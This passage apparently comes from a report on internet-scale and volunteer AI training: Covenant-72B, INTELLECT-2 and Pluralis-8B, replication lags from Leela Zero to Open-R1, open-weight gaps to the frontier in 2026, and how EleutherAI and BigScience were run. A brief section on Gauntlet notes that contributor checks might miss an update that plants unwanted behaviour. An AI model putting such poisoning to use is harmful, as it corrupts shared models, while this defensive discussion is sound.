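For a model with 72 billion parameters, the upload is about 2 gigabytes per round. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds per round, so the GPUs were computing 94.5 per cent of the time. But they also give limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, and the upload alone would take 143 seconds at that speed. The figures would be much closer to consistent if the limits were in megabytes per second, in which case the run needed far faster connections than most homes have.

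At least 70 participants contributed over the run, but on average only 17 counted towards each round. Those 17 supplied about 135 GPUs, compared with the 384 older GPUs used to train BLOOM. At the reported pace, the run would have taken about 80 days. Fewer people took part than the developers had planned for, so they extended the schedule by holding the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps.

Lidin and colleagues tested all the models below without worked examples. K2 and LLaMA-2-70B trained in ordinary data centres.

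| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
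| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B performed nearly as well as a model that Meta released in 2023, with little more than half as many training tokens. Its small lead on MMLU may be partly due to its final training phase, in which about a quarter of the text was instruction examples. *ImportAI 449* (2026) described Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned for 2026. Covenant AI released the weights under an Apache licence, so anyone can use and modify them.

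### INTELLECT-2 and the return of Leela's method

Reinforcement learning for language models is similar to self-play. The model attempts mathematics and programming problems, software checks the answers, and training makes the successful reasoning more likely. Machines need only the current weights to generate attempts, so scattered machines can do it independently.

Prime Intellect divided the work this way for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Outside contributors generated answers while trusted central machines did the training (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). Relay servers sent out new weights while contributors kept working with slightly older ones. Epoch AI counts more than 800 contributing machines and puts the compute for generating answers at four times the compute for training.

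INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model, and its developers report that it improved on the original. Its contributors therefore refined a finished model, whereas Leela Zero's started from random weights. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect trained the next model in the series, INTELLECT-3, in one place rather than across the internet.

### Splitting the model between consumer GPUs

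DiLoCo requires each site to hold the whole model, which is why Covenant-72B's participants needed such expensive servers. The start-up Pluralis splits the model by layers instead, so a single consumer GPU can hold one part. Pluralis first tried this in public with a 7.5-billion-parameter model and more than 1,700 consumer GPUs. From 14 May to 23 June 2026, it trained a second model, Pluralis-8B, on 500 billion tokens using machines from 330 contributors.

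Machines that hold different layers must send each other the intermediate results for every passage of text. In Pluralis-8B, these results are 5,120 numbers per token at each boundary between machines, or 671 megabits for a 4,096-token passage. Sending them over a 200-megabit-per-second connection, the slowest that Pluralis accepted, would take more than three seconds, while a contributor's GPU typically needed less than 0.3 seconds to compute its part.

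Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cut the traffic between machines a hundredfold by restricting what each layer can produce. A transformer's layers add their outputs to a running total that passes through the network. If every output is a mixture of the same 51 or so fixed patterns, so is the total, except for a part that both machines already know. For each token, the sender can then transmit one coefficient per pattern instead of 5,120 numbers, and the receiver can rebuild the total exactly. The restriction leaves the model with only 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while an unrestricted version would have about 12 billion.

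Several machines held copies of each group of layers, and every 20 steps they averaged 5 per cent of their weights in the background. Relative to the GPUs' rated capacity, the run was 63 per cent as efficient as a published run on an H100 cluster. Its training error was slightly higher than that of a centralized comparison run, which covered fewer than half of the steps. The comparison run used the same compression, so it shows that unreliable machines did little harm but doesn't measure any harm from the compression.

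Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the full weights under this design. But Pluralis had machines at every stage of Pluralis-8B, so the company could have assembled the whole model. It alone ran the first and last groups of layers, which accounted for 30 per cent of the computing capacity.

Two other projects advertise higher parameter counts. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a 100-billion-parameter model that the company Macrocosmos split among 48 rented GPUs in 2026. Macrocosmos stopped training after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, far too few to produce a useful model. The company 0G promotes DiLoCoX, a 107-billion-parameter system, but calls it a training framework, whereas it calls Covenant-72B a model.

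### Compute compared with the frontier

The compute figures below use the earlier formula of six operations per parameter per token, except for Pluralis-8B, whose developers measured it.

| Run | Date | Compute (operations) | Share of GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | October–November 2024 | 6.0 × 10²² | 19% |
| Consilience, first run | 2025 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 93% |
| Covenant-72B | Announced March 2026 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 153% |
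| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 3.1 × 10²² | 10% |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.2% |

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B's compute falls within the range Epoch gave for those runs. Epoch also found that the compute of internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. But Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as Consilience, so recent growth looks much slower.

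Epoch AI thinks that larger runs are technically feasible but doubts that their organisers can gather enough machines. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, had the largest volunteer network on record. At its peak, it could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly 40 times Covenant-72B's total. That would have been enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation, but well short of the frontier in 2025. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans for a much larger run on the section of Bittensor where Covenant-72B trained.

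### Checking strangers' work

A bad update directly changes the shared weights, whereas a bad self-play game has little effect because it is one of hundreds of thousands. The 2021 volunteer run, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience chose their participants to guard against bad updates. Covenant-72B accepted work from strangers and tested it with a system called Gauntlet.

Gauntlet measures the model's error on a small sample of text before and after applying a participant's update. If the update improves the model more on random text than on the text assigned to that participant, the participant gets a negative score, because the update was probably copied from someone else. Gauntlet tests only some participants each round, so it keeps a running ranking, and it scales updates to stop an unusually large one from dominating. On average, 24 participants submitted updates and 17 were counted, partly because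 the developers capped the number counted at 20 and wanted replacements ready. These tests can catch useless work, but they might miss an update that lowers the average error while also planting some unwanted behaviour.

INTELLECT-2's answers were easier to check. As a contributor's machine generated text, it recorded a fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens. A trusted machine then ran the finished text through the model and compared fingerprints. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. The comparison exposes contributors who use a different model, such as one that needs less compute. Other checks catch answers that stop too early, and a formula assigns the problems so that contributors can't pick easy ones.

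Pluralis relied heavily on screening participants before they joined. A central server confirmed that each applicant was running unmodified software and had adequate hardware, then issued a short-lived credential that other machines could verify. Pluralis could remove a participant by refusing to renew the credential.

### Tokens and what is left of volunteering

Bittensor rewards contributors with cryptocurrency tokens, and for Covenant-72B the rewards depended on Gauntlet's scores. Lidin and colleagues credit this system with attracting new participants quickly when others left. But joining was expensive. Cruz, whose company has a rival system, estimates that a suitable server rents for about $50 an hour. At that price, 17 servers for 80 days would cost about $1.6 million, which few people would spend without expecting payment.

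The payments were soon in dispute. On 9 April 2026, a month after announcing the model, Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that the company accused Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder who had helped write the Gauntlet paper, of keeping control of the supposedly decentralized network. Bittensor's token, which contributors relied on for payment, fell 15 per cent in a day. Covenant AI also alleged that Steeves had suspended token payments to its section of the network. Steeves denied having the power to do this, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

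Anyone could contribute computing power to Covenant-72B, but participants earned tokens for it, so they were not volunteers in the sense used for Leela Zero. INTELLECT-1 is a mixed case because outsiders donated computing power to a project that a company designed and ran.

Pluralis-8B most resembled Leela Zero, as its contributors ran ordinary graphics cards at home or elsewhere and followed their rankings on a public dashboard. But they needed at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which most home PCs lack. Pluralis also admitted only about 60 contributors at a time. People tried to join from 612 internet addresses, and 404 of those were never admitted. Leela Zero could use games from every volunteer's PC, but with too many copies of a language model's layers, the copies drift apart and the model learns more slowly.

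## How long it took to match the original results

Replication lag is the time from the publication of a result to the release of an open-weight model that matches it on a stated measure. An open model can match the original's method, size or performance, and the lag can be weeks or years depending on which is measured. The Leela Zero project published a network trained by AlphaGo Zero's method after about three weeks. Leela Zero took about five months to start beating strong professionals, and nobody outside DeepMind could test it against AlphaGo Zero.

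The table counts from the first public paper or announcement. OpenGPT-2 is a copy of GPT-2 by two graduate students at Brown University.

| Original | Open model | Lag | What it matched | What it did not match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | Leela Zero's first network, November 2017 | 3 weeks | Training method | Size and strength |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | Leela Zero, March 2018 | 5 months | Ability to beat professionals | Size; strength against the original unknown |
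| AlphaZero, December 2017 | Leela Chess Zero's first self-play, February 2018 | 2 months | Training method, apart from undisclosed settings | Strength |
| AlphaZero, December 2017 | Leela Chess Zero, January 2019 | 13 months | Score against Stockfish 8 | Exact match conditions |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months | Size and, roughly, test scores | OpenAI's private training text |
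| GPT-3, May 2020 | GPT-J-6B, June 2021 | 12 months | Approximately, OpenAI's version with 6.7 billion parameters | The full GPT-3 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | GPT-NeoX-20B, February 2022 | 20 months | Performance expected of a GPT-3 with 20 billion parameters | The full GPT-3 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | Size; scores on ten of 16 tests | Free download, since Meta vetted applicants |
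| GPT-3, May 2020 | BLOOM, July 2022 | 25 months | Size; overall score on English tests | Training recipe, since BLOOM is multilingual |

Copying a method took weeks or months, but matching the original's size or performance took longer the more compute the original had used. A full-size copy of GPT-2 appeared after six months, while one of GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters, took almost two years.

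The time to match a result also depends on the starting date. Leela matched AlphaZero's result against Stockfish about a month after DeepMind's full AlphaZero paper came out in December 2018. The 13 months in the table are counted from an earlier date, so they include time the volunteers spent guessing at settings.

A lag may also be short because the chosen result was easier to match. GPT-J, for example, took 12 months to come close to a smaller version of GPT-3 with about a 26th of the full model's parameters.

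### Cottier's study of GPT-3's spread

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study by Ben Cottier, examines how other organisations came to have models like GPT-3. Cottier's published database, which underlies the study, defines a GPT-3-like model as a dense language model (one that uses all its weights for every token) trained with about as much compute as GPT-3 or more. Cottier searched for such models up to September 2022 and found 13. The study combines this survey with case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, and draws on published papers and conversations with developers. Most of its figures are estimates with stated ranges.

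DeepMind needed only seven months to produce a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, which it finished training in December 2020 and kept private. The study puts the first successful, deliberate replication at 23 months, when Meta published OPT-175B. It also treats OPT-175B as the first equally good open model, but people had to apply to Meta for access, so it wasn't open-weight in the sense used here. BLOOM, two months later, is a better end point for open-weight models. Even in November 2022, Cottier was 90 per cent confident that no model anyone could download was clearly better than GPT-3.

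Cottier considered EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX the only other project that had clearly set out to replicate GPT-3, and judged that it had not succeeded. That is correct for the full 175-billion-parameter model. Cottier was also 85 per cent confident that universities, independent groups and very small companies had not replicated GPT-3 without help from larger organisations.

The main obstacle was compute, which Cottier estimates made up 87 per cent of the combined cost of computing and salaries. Waiting made it cheaper. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million and OPT-175B's cost $1.7 million, a difference due mostly to Meta's newer GPUs. With experiments and failed runs included, the estimates rise to $49 million and $6 million.

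The study ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that helped most, followed by sponsors who supplied computing and by free software for training large models. EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience all relied on such software from Nvidia and Microsoft. Publicity mattered because some companies could have built a model like GPT-3 earlier but had not thought it worthwhile. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up work on large language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

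Better knowledge of scaling could also have shortened the lag. Using the scaling rules that DeepMind published in March 2022, Cottier calculates that a model with about 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion training tokens would have predicted text as well as GPT-3, with a third of the compute. EleutherAI's 96 GPUs could have trained it in about 140 days, compared with 420 for a full-size copy. But EleutherAI had released GPT-NeoX-20B a month before the rules came out, and 1.2 trillion tokens would have required three passes over the Pile. A model that predicted text as well as GPT-3 also wouldn't necessarily have matched its test scores.

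### Reaching a target while the frontier moves

Open models' lag behind GPT-3 is fixed once one of them has matched it, but their lag behind the frontier keeps changing. On a given date, the lag behind the frontier is the number of days since a closed model first reached the level of the best open model. It grows by a day every day that nobody releases a better open model.

BigScience began work in May 2021, with GPT-3 as its point of comparison. Google published PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that was much better than GPT-3, in April 2022, while BigScience was still training its own model, BLOOM. BigScience released BLOOM that July. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

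GPT-3 used about 22 times as much training compute as GPT-J, which was released in June 2021. BLOOM used 28 times as much as GPT-J, which was more than GPT-3. But GPT-4, released eight months after BLOOM, used about 54 times as much as BLOOM. Compute is only a rough guide to ability, since developers also learned to use it better.

The same thing happened in chess, where Leela Chess Zero very probably passed the published AlphaZero but then fell behind Stockfish, another open program.

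### The distance in late 2026

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) applies this kind of measurement to recent language models. He looks up each open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high.

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, led with 368. Raschka points out that companies may have had private models at these levels earlier, so the gap to the best models in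 existence could be longer.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. It also found that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes about seven months. The four-month and seven-month figures probably differ because the frontier moves in jumps. A new closed model often scores well above what an open model later reaches, so the open model is further behind in points than the dates suggest.

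Estimates based on other abilities vary more. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of partly assembled furniture. Estimates for cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, come from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Alexander Barry.

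| Estimate | Date | Ability | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall | 3 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

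A one-month difference between the overall figures means little. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, spans 148 to 159 points, which is nearly a year's progress at the current rate. AISI did find a change in its own tests, where the cyber gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

The measured gap may depend more on the choice of tests than on the date. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and estimates a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on those whose questions are private. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the test's questions can end up in the training text, so the private figure probably better reflects how a model handles unfamiliar work. Three months is a fair summary of the overall scores in December 2026, but it's near the low end of the range for particular abilities.

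### Companies now make the open models near the frontier

The leading models in these estimates come from companies, including Moonshot, Amazon and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models used in both cyber comparisons. Lambert's (2026) timeline of important open-weight models in *Open Language Models* begins with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 and continues with releases from Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and other companies, but includes no volunteer projects. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, an article in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a disputed six to nine. It credited Moonshot with steady work on data, algorithms and other known areas.

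Matching recent models takes far more compute than volunteers have had. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about 100 times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B and 12 times as many as Covenant-72B, the largest completed training run over the internet. Covenant-72B performed nearly as well as Meta's Llama 2, which came out in July 2023, so in March 2026 it was about 32 months behind a model whose weights were already public.

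Most of these company models aren't replications, because their makers weren't trying to rebuild a particular closed model. The releases also leave out much of what a replicator would need. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied all the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Lambert puts EleutherAI's later Pythia models in a separate group of projects that publish their data and code along with the weights.

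### Open-R1 and the small copies of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek also published a report on the training method but withheld the training data and code. Outsiders could therefore try to replicate the method with the finished model already in hand.

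The central part of the method was reinforcement learning, which INTELLECT-2 also used. In DeepSeek's version, GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. Each answer gets a reward r, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the algorithm compares it with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the group provides no training signal. The method therefore needs a model that can already solve some of the problems.

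Hugging Face started its Open-R1 project about a week after DeepSeek's release, using its own staff and outside contributors. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) sets out three steps:

1. Use R1 to write a large set of worked solutions, and train smaller models on them, as DeepSeek had done.
2. Replicate the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1.
3. Take a base model, one trained only to predict text, through the whole sequence of training stages.

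Hugging Face completed the first step on 26 May 2025, about four months after R1's release. It published 350,000 checked solutions and a model with 7 billion parameters. It compared this model with DeepSeek's own small model, built from the same base, by the percentage of answers each got right.

| Test | Open-R1's model | DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 52.7 | 51.3 |
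| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.4 | 37.4 |

This is close to a match, apart from the lower score on MATH-500. The small lead on AIME is not meaningful, because the test has only 30 problems. When Hugging Face tested DeepSeek's model separately, the model scored 50.8 per cent on AIME, below the 55.5 DeepSeek had reported. DeepSeek didn't report how many answers it had sampled per question on each test, which Hugging Face thinks probably explains such differences.

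The first step still depended on R1, which wrote the solutions that the smaller model learned from. This step showed that outsiders could rebuild DeepSeek's missing dataset but did not test how R1 had learned to reason. A year later, the project's page did not list either of the other steps as complete. Even the first step required more computing power than most hobbyists could afford. Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, a progress report from the project's first week, describes using 32 H100 GPUs to run R1 efficiently, partly because R1's answers averaged 6,000 tokens.

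Others tested the reinforcement learning itself on much smaller models. Within two weeks of R1's release, a project called TinyZero had reproduced what DeepSeek called the "aha moment", when a model begins to reconsider its own working. It used a 3-billion-parameter model and cost less than $30. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported that reasoning also emerged in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The programmer Will Brown reproduced a basic training curve with a 1-billion-parameter model.

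The lag in reproducing the method was about two weeks, even shorter than Leela Zero's. Small teams can still check a new training method quickly if the developer describes it and a suitable base model is available. But these experiments reproduced the learning mechanism without approaching R1's performance. Unlike Leela Zero's run, they also started with models already trained on large amounts of text.

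## Who coordinated the projects and who paid for the computing

Leela Zero had one maintainer, and Leela Chess Zero had a small team of developers with many helpers. EleutherAI was a chat group with an informal core, while BigScience was a workshop that grew to about 30 working groups. None of the four projects had authority over most of its contributors, but in each a few people controlled the server, the code or access to large machines.

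### Who could make which decisions

The table describes how the projects worked in practice. Some entries are inferences from who ran the server or held the computing time.

| Decision | Leela Zero | Leela Chess Zero | EleutherAI, to 2022 | BigScience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Pascutto | Linscott, later the developers | Any member who could attract helpers | Hugging Face and two French computing bodies, then the working groups |
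| Accept code | Pascutto | The developers | Each project's leading members | The working groups, through GitHub |
| Start a large run | Pascutto | Developers who ran the server | A project team with a share of the donated machines | The organisers, once the grant began |
| Stop it | Pascutto | Developers who ran the server | The project team | The organisers, or the end of the grant |

Pascutto's control of Leela Zero had limits, because volunteers could leave. Dave Sigaty, who left a PC generating games at night for a couple of years, described the project's decline in the forum thread *Leela Zero has less and less people helping to train* (2020). When Pascutto planned to stop, others wanted to continue until the project reached the roughly 30 million games of AlphaGo Zero's longer run. But by July 2020 fewer than 50 connected machines were playing about 3,000 games a day. Sigaty estimated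 that the last ten million games would take another ten years at that rate. He had already switched to KataGo for studying Go. Another user pointed out that KataGo supported handicap games and variable komi, while Leela Zero had kept to its scientific goal.

Leela Chess Zero soon had more than one leading programmer. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, a team around Alexander Lyashuk rewrote Linscott's program to improve its performance. Volunteers supplied the games, but the developers chose the training settings and changed them partway through the Test30 training run.

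EleutherAI had no formal membership. Phang and colleagues explain that a project usually began with one person's small experiment. If others became interested, that person recruited helpers and, once the plan was clear, asked for some of the group's shared computing. Phang and colleagues describe no procedure for choosing between competing requests.

Anyone could join EleutherAI, but a few organisers decided matters that affected the whole group. When few people voted on the group's name in 2020, Leahy announced the choice. On leaving the leadership, Leahy wrote of "handing full control and responsibility for EleutherAI to my trusted friends".

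*BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) traces the project of the same name to talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS. GENCI is the public body that built the Jean Zay supercomputer, and IDRIS is the centre that operates it. The three soon settled on a language model with around 100 billion parameters. The project then opened to outsiders and grew from the ten working groups first proposed to 30, on subjects ranging from tokenizers to data law.

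Each BigScience group had chairs who organised its work, and the groups were meant to decide by consensus after addressing the concerns of everyone affected. The supercomputer's schedule left little time for this. When the groups had not finished as a deadline approached, Hugging Face often assigned its own resources to the problem. Akiki and colleagues think it "far from certain" that the project would have achieved as much without those resources.

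### Joining, and who did the work

Volunteers could join Leela Zero without opening an account. On 17 November 2017, a week after the first network came out, a user in *Leela Zero + AutoGTP for Windows released* (2017) reported 1,000 contributors and more than 50,000 games. But without accounts, the project couldn't easily trace bad data to its source. SAI, an offshoot of Leela Zero, required a username and password so its developers could contact people whose machines were uploading faulty games.

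People joined EleutherAI by entering its Discord server and finding something useful to do. Janko Prester, a front-end engineer, got involved because the group's machine-learning engineers needed JavaScript and hated writing it. Shivanshu Purohit watched at first, then joined in and found a first stable job partly through friends in the group. By 2023 Purohit was one of the three people running EleutherAI.

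Author lists give a rough idea of EleutherAI's core. GPT-Neo has five authors, the Pile has 12 and GPT-NeoX-20B has 17, according to the references in Phang and colleagues' paper. Four people appear on all three lists: the founders Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao, and Stella Biderman, who later became the institute's director. GPT-J has two authors, Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki. These lists probably miss people who fixed a bug or answered questions, but they suggest that building a language model depended more on a few committed engineers than on a large number of contributors.

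BigScience was harder to enter because most discussion took place in Hugging Face's private Slack workspace. The organisers sent invitations and sought participants outside their own networks by approaching universities, national libraries and advocacy groups. More than 1,200 people registered, but Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work for only 365 of them, or about 30 per cent.

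Training BLOOM took fewer people than the project involved. Akiki and colleagues write that the engineering group, some of the modelling groups and a few people to filter an existing dataset could have trained a multilingual model. Most of the other participants worked on the project's wider aims, such as involving speakers of many languages and studying the legal and social effects of the technology.

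Most of the 24 people who answered a survey at the end of BigScience had joined voluntarily, without being explicitly paid to take part. This is some support for treating BLOOM as partly a volunteer project, but 24 people out of 1,200 may not be typical, and some may have worked on it during their salaried hours.

### Credit for unpaid work

Researchers can use a published paper to get a job or a university place, so authorship was a useful reward for people who worked on language models. Akiki and colleagues list it among the reasons people joined BigScience, along with training, visibility and a belief in the project. Most people who ran Leela Zero's client could not expect this reward. Sigaty said that taking part "made me feel good", while admitting that a weak home PC had contributed little.

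EleutherAI's openness made it harder for members to get credit for their ideas. They discussed unfinished ideas in public channels, where anyone could take one and publish it without naming them. A company or well-funded university group could also run the experiment first. Members responded by writing up minor findings on the group's blog and citing their own tweets in papers. Phang and colleagues concede that this wasn't always enough, but they accept losing some credit in order to work in public.

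### What the participants say went wrong

EleutherAI's main problem was keeping members involved. Phang and colleagues report that members who began a project with enthusiasm sometimes drifted away, or delivered their work late or not at all. Several projects took a long time to finish, and the group needed about a year to write up VQGAN-CLIP, its popular method for making images from text.

In January 2021, Phil Wang and Eric Alcaide began a more ambitious project, a copy of AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The group around it grew large enough to move to its own server by June, but the copy was still unfinished in July. Another project, OpenFold, later retrained AlphaFold2, and EleutherAI describes its own part in that work as minor.

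BigScience had more trouble with coordination. Survey respondents rated communication within their working groups highly and communication between groups much lower. People who joined late struggled to navigate the many groups and channels. Most suggestions for a future project were for more steering, more funding or a chance to join earlier.

The schedule made this worse. Ideally, BigScience would have set rules for handling data, then found sources, cleaned the text and analysed it, but the dates on Jean Zay were fixed, so the groups had to do much of this work at the same time. Two Hugging Face employees, one of them part-time, served as programme managers. Akiki and colleagues say that planning would have been even harder without them, and recommend that future projects put significant resources into such roles early.

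### Who supplied the machines

The volunteers for the game programs mostly used their own graphics cards, but cloud companies also contributed computing through free trials, perhaps unintentionally. Leela Zero linked to instructions for running its client on free trials of Google's and Microsoft's clouds. In October 2018, Leela Chess Zero told volunteers that one V100, a data-centre GPU, could play about 600 games an hour on Google Cloud. At that rate, it would play about 14,400 games a day, as many as 144 weak home machines playing 100 games a day each, which the project had welcomed earlier that year. The two figures may refer to networks of different sizes, so the ratio is approximate.

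EleutherAI at first relied on Leahy's access to Google's free TPU programme, so it depended on one member's account as well as on Google. On 2 January 2021, Biderman announced the agreement with CoreWeave, which gave the group a second source of computing.

According to EleutherAI, the group would thank CoreWeave "very loudly" in return for the GPUs, publish the weights for anyone to use, and distil the model by training a smaller, easier-to-run one to imitate it. Neither side would pay the other. EleutherAI had already planned to publish and distil the model. Biderman said that CoreWeave liked open-source code and wanted to break Microsoft's monopoly. CoreWeave presumably also saw a commercial benefit, since it rents out GPUs and anyone running a large open model needs them.

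BigScience stressed openness, inclusion and responsibility in its request for a French computing grant, so the public sponsor knew from the start that the project's aims went beyond engineering. BigScience had no funding beyond computing, so it couldn't pay contributors or buy licences for text.

### Did the sponsors run the projects?

The sponsors were arguably the real central authority, because the volunteers could not train a large language model without their machines. The best evidence is the GPU shortage that delayed GPT-NeoX. EleutherAI's code was ready for a much larger model, so the supply of hardware largely determined the model's size and timing.

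However, the shortage is better evidence that EleutherAI depended on CoreWeave than that CoreWeave directed it. The company was struggling to find GPUs, and nothing in EleutherAI's account suggests that CoreWeave withheld them to influence the group's plans. The group also kept working during the delay, because it could train GPT-J on TPUs from its other sponsor, Google.

EleutherAI also seems to have used the machines it had without close supervision from a sponsor. For example, one member connected some unused GPUs to a chat bot that drew pictures on request, and by July 2021 the bot had produced more than 35,000 images.

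A sponsor's authority is easier to judge when the sponsor and the project want different things, as happened later at EleutherAI. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), a prominent venture capitalist promised to raise $100 million, more than 30 times the group's annual budget, if it gave up its non-profit status, and Biderman refused. EleutherAI had other funders by then, so it gave up a chance to grow but didn't put its survival at risk. If CoreWeave had insisted in 2021 on keeping the weights private, EleutherAI would have found it harder to refuse.

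GENCI, the public sponsor that provided the supercomputer for BigScience, mainly influenced the schedule and the maximum size of the model. Hugging Face had more say in the daily work and came closer to being a central authority, because it had helped choose the goal, hosted the discussions, employed the programme managers and stepped in when work stalled.

### EleutherAI becomes an institute

By early 2023 EleutherAI had lost several of its leaders. Leahy and Black had founded Conjecture, which researches how to keep AI systems aligned with human values. Louis Castricato had started CarperAI, a lab that trains models on human preferences, and Tanishq Abraham had started MedARC, which applies AI to medicine. Others had taken jobs elsewhere. EleutherAI concluded that most contributors could not keep doing advanced research on top of a 40-hour working week.

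Biderman had a day job as an AI researcher at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. In LBC Group's *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit*, Biderman said a formal organisation could hire full-time staff and take on longer projects than a volunteer group could. The nonprofit's backers included Stability AI, Hugging Face, Canva, the cloud company Lambda Labs and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* also lists CoreWeave.

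Biderman, Purohit and Curtis Huebner ran the new institute, and its board included Leahy and the computer scientist Colin Raffel. EleutherAI announced that more than 20 regular contributors were now doing research full-time.

Incorporation let EleutherAI pay salaries, but it still lacked the means to compete with large companies. Its annual budget was under $3 million in early 2025, about half of what DeepSeek said it had spent on training its chatbot. Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute*, a profile drawn from tax records, puts EleutherAI's yearly revenue at $2.8 million. Employees also kept leaving, now because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google paid them three or four times as much.

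The institute still relied on others for large machines. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum, Biderman described a joint grant with LAION and the Canadian institute Mila to use the US government's largest supercomputer. Biderman called it the only major grant on that machine for research to advance AI, and urged the government to fund more public computing. Biderman said university students in France and China could run experiments that their American counterparts "would not dream of".

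In 2023 EleutherAI announced a group of 20-odd full-time researchers, although some of them may never have been on its payroll. By late 2026 it had a staff of 15. It no longer tries to build the largest open models, because companies with far more money now do that. Its staff and volunteers build openly licensed text collections and small models for research, study how models learn, and look for safeguards that still work after someone has altered an open-weight model.

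The Discord server is still open, and EleutherAI makes little distinction there between employees and volunteers. But it now asks people who want to learn about AI research to mainly watch. In 2022, Phang and colleagues wrote proudly of newcomers with little background in computer science who became core contributors or led projects within weeks.

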